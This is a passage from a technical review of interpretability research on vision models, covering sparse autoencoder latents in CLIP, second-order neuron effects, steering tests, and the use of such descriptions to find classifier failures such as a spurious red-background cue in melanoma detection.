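Edits that switched many latents on and off indiscriminately could also produce a high score, so Klotz and colleagues checked the latents matched to attributes that the edit should not have changed. These changed state in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB, which they consider low, though the synCUB rate is still about one in five. Some of these changes are legitimate, because attributes such as "yellow head" and "yellow throat" can share a latent for yellow. Running photographs through the generator without changing any attribute would show how many of the other changes come from the editing itself.

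### Telling trained SAEs from untrained ones

Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an SAE that had random weights and with random activations. The matching score was clearly lower in both cases, and the perturbation score fell almost to zero. The Monosemanticity Score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, which measures how similar the images that activate a unit are to each other, hardly changed on either collection. A measure of how well an SAE preserves close neighbours among images was even higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

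This is good evidence against using the average Monosemanticity Score to judge a whole SAE. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the score was not designed for this, and it may still be useful for comparing individual latents. The untrained SAE also received its input from a trained CLIP model, which gives similar images similar activations. A random latent can therefore respond to images that look alike without matching any annotated concept.

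### More latents, better matches, weaker responses

A larger SAE offers more latents to choose from, so some will match an attribute by chance. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the matching score of an untrained SAE of the same size. The table shows what happened in SAEs trained on CLIP's activations as the number of latents grew from 128 to 4,096:

| SAE | Matching score, CUB | Perturbation score, synCUB | Perturbation score, synCOCO |
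|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | rises up to 2,048 latents | peaks early, then falls sharply | falls at large sizes |
| BatchTopK | peaks at 512 | follows the matching score | falls at large sizes |
| Matryoshka | peaks at 256 | follows the matching score | peaks at 2,048 |
| JumpReLU | rises from 256 to 4,096 | roughly steady | falls only at 4,096 |

(The four designs differ mainly in how they keep most latents at zero. Matryoshka SAEs also nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.)

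On COCO, the matching scores of all four designs rose and then levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents. The perturbation scores of most designs then fell. Someone who chose an SAE by its match with the annotations could therefore pick one whose latents respond less reliably to the objects themselves.

The two scores were positively correlated on synCUB across designs and sizes. On synCOCO, the correlation was close to zero for the group search and negative for single latents. Klotz and colleagues conclude that the scores largely agree, but this conclusion fits the bird images in synCUB much better than the everyday scenes in synCOCO.

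They recommend SAEs of moderate size, but the best size varied with the SAE design and the image collection. The decline was milder with DINOv2, and on synCUB the Matryoshka SAEs had their highest perturbation scores at the largest sizes. Their largest SAE has only a third as many latents as the SAEs of Chiaburu and colleagues, so the results are weak evidence about SAEs of that size.

In a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents, the latent that best matched "sports ball" may instead respond to rackets, courts or players. Its four top-activating images all show tennis, and one has no visible ball. Removing the ball from a tennis photograph while leaving the player in place could show whether the latent responds to the ball.

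The annotations also cause errors. For "orange upperparts", three of the four top images lacked that annotation because the orange plumage was on the underside of the bird. The latents had evidently matched the colour but not its position. For "striped breast", a bird with visible stripes was missing the annotation, so a correct response counted as an error. Latents for anything outside the list, such as grass or a blurred background, have no correct match.

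### From the image to the output

Klotz and colleagues describe their edits as testing causal alignment. The edits test whether changing the image changes the latent, but not whether the latent affects what the network does next, because the researchers do not change the latent itself or look at the output.

Tests of that second step are less common. In their survey of research on language models, Feldhus and Kopf list ten studies that tested descriptions by simulation and three that tested them by intervening on the unit. An early intervention test on vision models removed the units that MILAN had labelled "text", but it tested a large group of units together.

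A description can also start from the output. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, describe a neuron by the direction in which it moves CLIP's final list of numbers for an image. They can compare that direction with words because CLIP puts images and texts in the same format.

### Tracing a neuron through CLIP

The main difficulty is isolating one neuron's effect. Each layer of CLIP's vision transformer has an attention step, which moves information between patches, and a second step, which processes each patch separately and contains the neurons. An extra position called the class token collects information from the patches and supplies the output. A neuron can influence that output in several ways:

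- Its direct effect is what it adds to the class token itself. For CLIP's neurons this is nearly the same for every image, so it explains little.
- Its indirect effect is the total change in the output when a researcher replaces the neuron's activation with its average. Later parts of the network often compensate for the change, which hides what the neuron was doing.
- Its second-order effect is what later attention steps carry from the neuron to the class token and straight on to the output.

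Gandelsman and colleagues calculate the second-order effect as

effect = Σ pᵢ · aᵢ · (P W w)

The sum runs over all patches and all later attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. pᵢ is the neuron's activation at patch i, and aᵢ is the share of the head's attention given to that patch. The list w is what the neuron adds to a patch when its activation is 1, W is the head's table of weights, and P converts the result into CLIP's shared format. If a neuron has activations of 2 and 5 at two patches, and one head gives them attention of 0.1 and 0.4, the neuron's effect through that head is 2 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.4 = 2.2 times the direction P W w. This direction is the same for every image.

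To measure how much these effects matter, the researchers replaced them with their averages for all neurons in layer 9 of a 12-layer CLIP model. ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6%. When they replaced the activations themselves, which allowed later parts of the network to adjust, accuracy was 52.3%.

The effects were concentrated in a few images. For each neuron, the researchers could replace the actual effect with the average effect on about 98% of images and lose little accuracy. Doing the same on the 100 images with the largest effects lowered accuracy substantially. Oikarinen and Weng had found that effects were spread much more evenly across images in a ResNet-50, but the two studies used different networks and ranked the images differently, so they may both be right.

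Using one direction per neuron kept CLIP's accuracy almost unchanged, although different heads could in principle send a neuron's contribution in different directions. Gandelsman and colleagues then approximated each direction as a weighted sum of text embeddings from a pool such as the 30,000 most common English words. The highest-ranked words for one neuron were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it had its largest effects included both cars and boats. Weights can be negative, as for a neuron that pushes the output towards "woodworking" and "cedar" but away from "swelling".

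These descriptions are still long. The reconstructed directions came close to CLIP's original accuracy only with 128 texts per neuron, so a list of four words leaves out much of the neuron's effect. High accuracy with all 128 texts also does not show that any particular word is right.

### Using the words to fool CLIP

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the words by predicting mistakes. If neurons that push towards "dog" also push towards "elephant", an elephant beside a cat might make CLIP answer "dog". For each pair of classes, they collected such words from 100 influential neurons, had a language model combine them into scenes, and generated 100 images. They removed images that contained the wrong class or lacked the right one, and repeated the experiment three times. The table shows the average number of images that fooled CLIP:

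| True class → CLIP's answer | Words from second-order effects | Words from indirect effects | Words similar to the class names | Words from random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse → automobile | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| dog → deer | 22.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| bird → frog | 8.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ship → automobile | 7.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

About 10% of the images succeeded on average, compared with 2% or less for the alternatives. The words therefore contain information about what the neurons do to the output, though the lead for birds and frogs is within the variation between runs. A 10% success rate is modest, and it applies to groups of neurons rather than single descriptions.

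The method also leaves out some routes to the output. A neuron can change which patches later layers attend to, or switch other neurons on and off, and the formula includes neither effect.

### Labels that fit the images but not the output

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the two kinds of evidence for 65,536 latents of an SAE trained on CLIP. They used CLIP-Dissect to label each latent with one of Broden's 1,197 concepts, and took the matching score as the measure of interpretability. To test each latent's effect on output, they used LLaVA, which encodes images with CLIP. They gave it a white image, forced the latent to a fixed value, and asked for one word describing the picture. The closer this word was in meaning to the label, the higher the latent's steering score.

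Forcing the latent labelled "dishwasher" made LLaVA answer "dishwasher". The latent labelled "rubble" produced "shadow", "plant" produced "fruit", and "file cabinet" produced "fax". The table divides all the latents at the average of each score:

| | Steering score below average | Steering score above average |
|---|---|---|
| Label score below average | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| Label score above average | 19.9% | 18.8% |

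Of the latents with above-average label scores, 49% also had above-average steering scores, compared with 41% of the rest. How well a label fit the images was therefore only a weak guide to the latent's effect. Because the cut-offs are averages, the table does not show how many labels are wrong. Some mismatches may also come from the short list of concepts, or from using a white image with one latent forced on, which is unlike anything LLaVA normally receives.

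*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* measures steering without using a label. It forces a latent to activate and records how CLIP's probabilities for a list of concepts change. The score is designed to be 1/n for a latent that spreads its effect evenly over n concepts. It can identify latents with a focused effect, but it does not test whether that effect matches the label.

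A mismatch may mean that the label is incomplete rather than wrong, because it describes only half of what the unit does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a language model. One feature activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it pushes the output towards war. A label must cover both the input and the output to show that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

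Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions based on activating texts were generally better at predicting what activates a feature, while descriptions based on outputs were better at predicting its effects. Combining the two usually did best on both. When they compared the two kinds of description for 100 SAE latents, the descriptions were similar for 41% and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, either the two descriptions covered complementary aspects, as in the war example, or the output-based description was a broader version of the one based on activating texts.

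For image classification, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, estimate how much each SAE latent contributes to CLIP's score for a particular image and text. They multiply the latent's activation by the rate at which the score changes with it. If the activation is 3 and the score rises by 0.02 per unit, the estimated contribution is 0.06. They found over 220 failure cases by looking for latents that contributed far more than usual. Some involved words with two meanings, such as "crane", where photographs of construction cranes scored highly for the bird class. The label "construction crane" could accurately describe the images that activate a latent without showing that the latent raises the score for a bird.

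In their study of skin cancer, they trained a linear classifier on the output of a medical CLIP model to tell melanoma from other skin lesions. One of the latents that contributed most to the answer "not melanoma" responded to a red hue in the background. When they added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on the other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

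Reddening an image changes many latents at once, so the test alone does not show that the red latent caused the errors. Dreyer and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier with random variation added along the direction associated with that latent, which made the latent's activation a less reliable clue. Adding red lowered the new classifier's accuracy on melanomas by about 5 percentage points, compared with 21 for the original. The latent still responded to red, but in the new classifier it counted as evidence for melanoma instead of against it.
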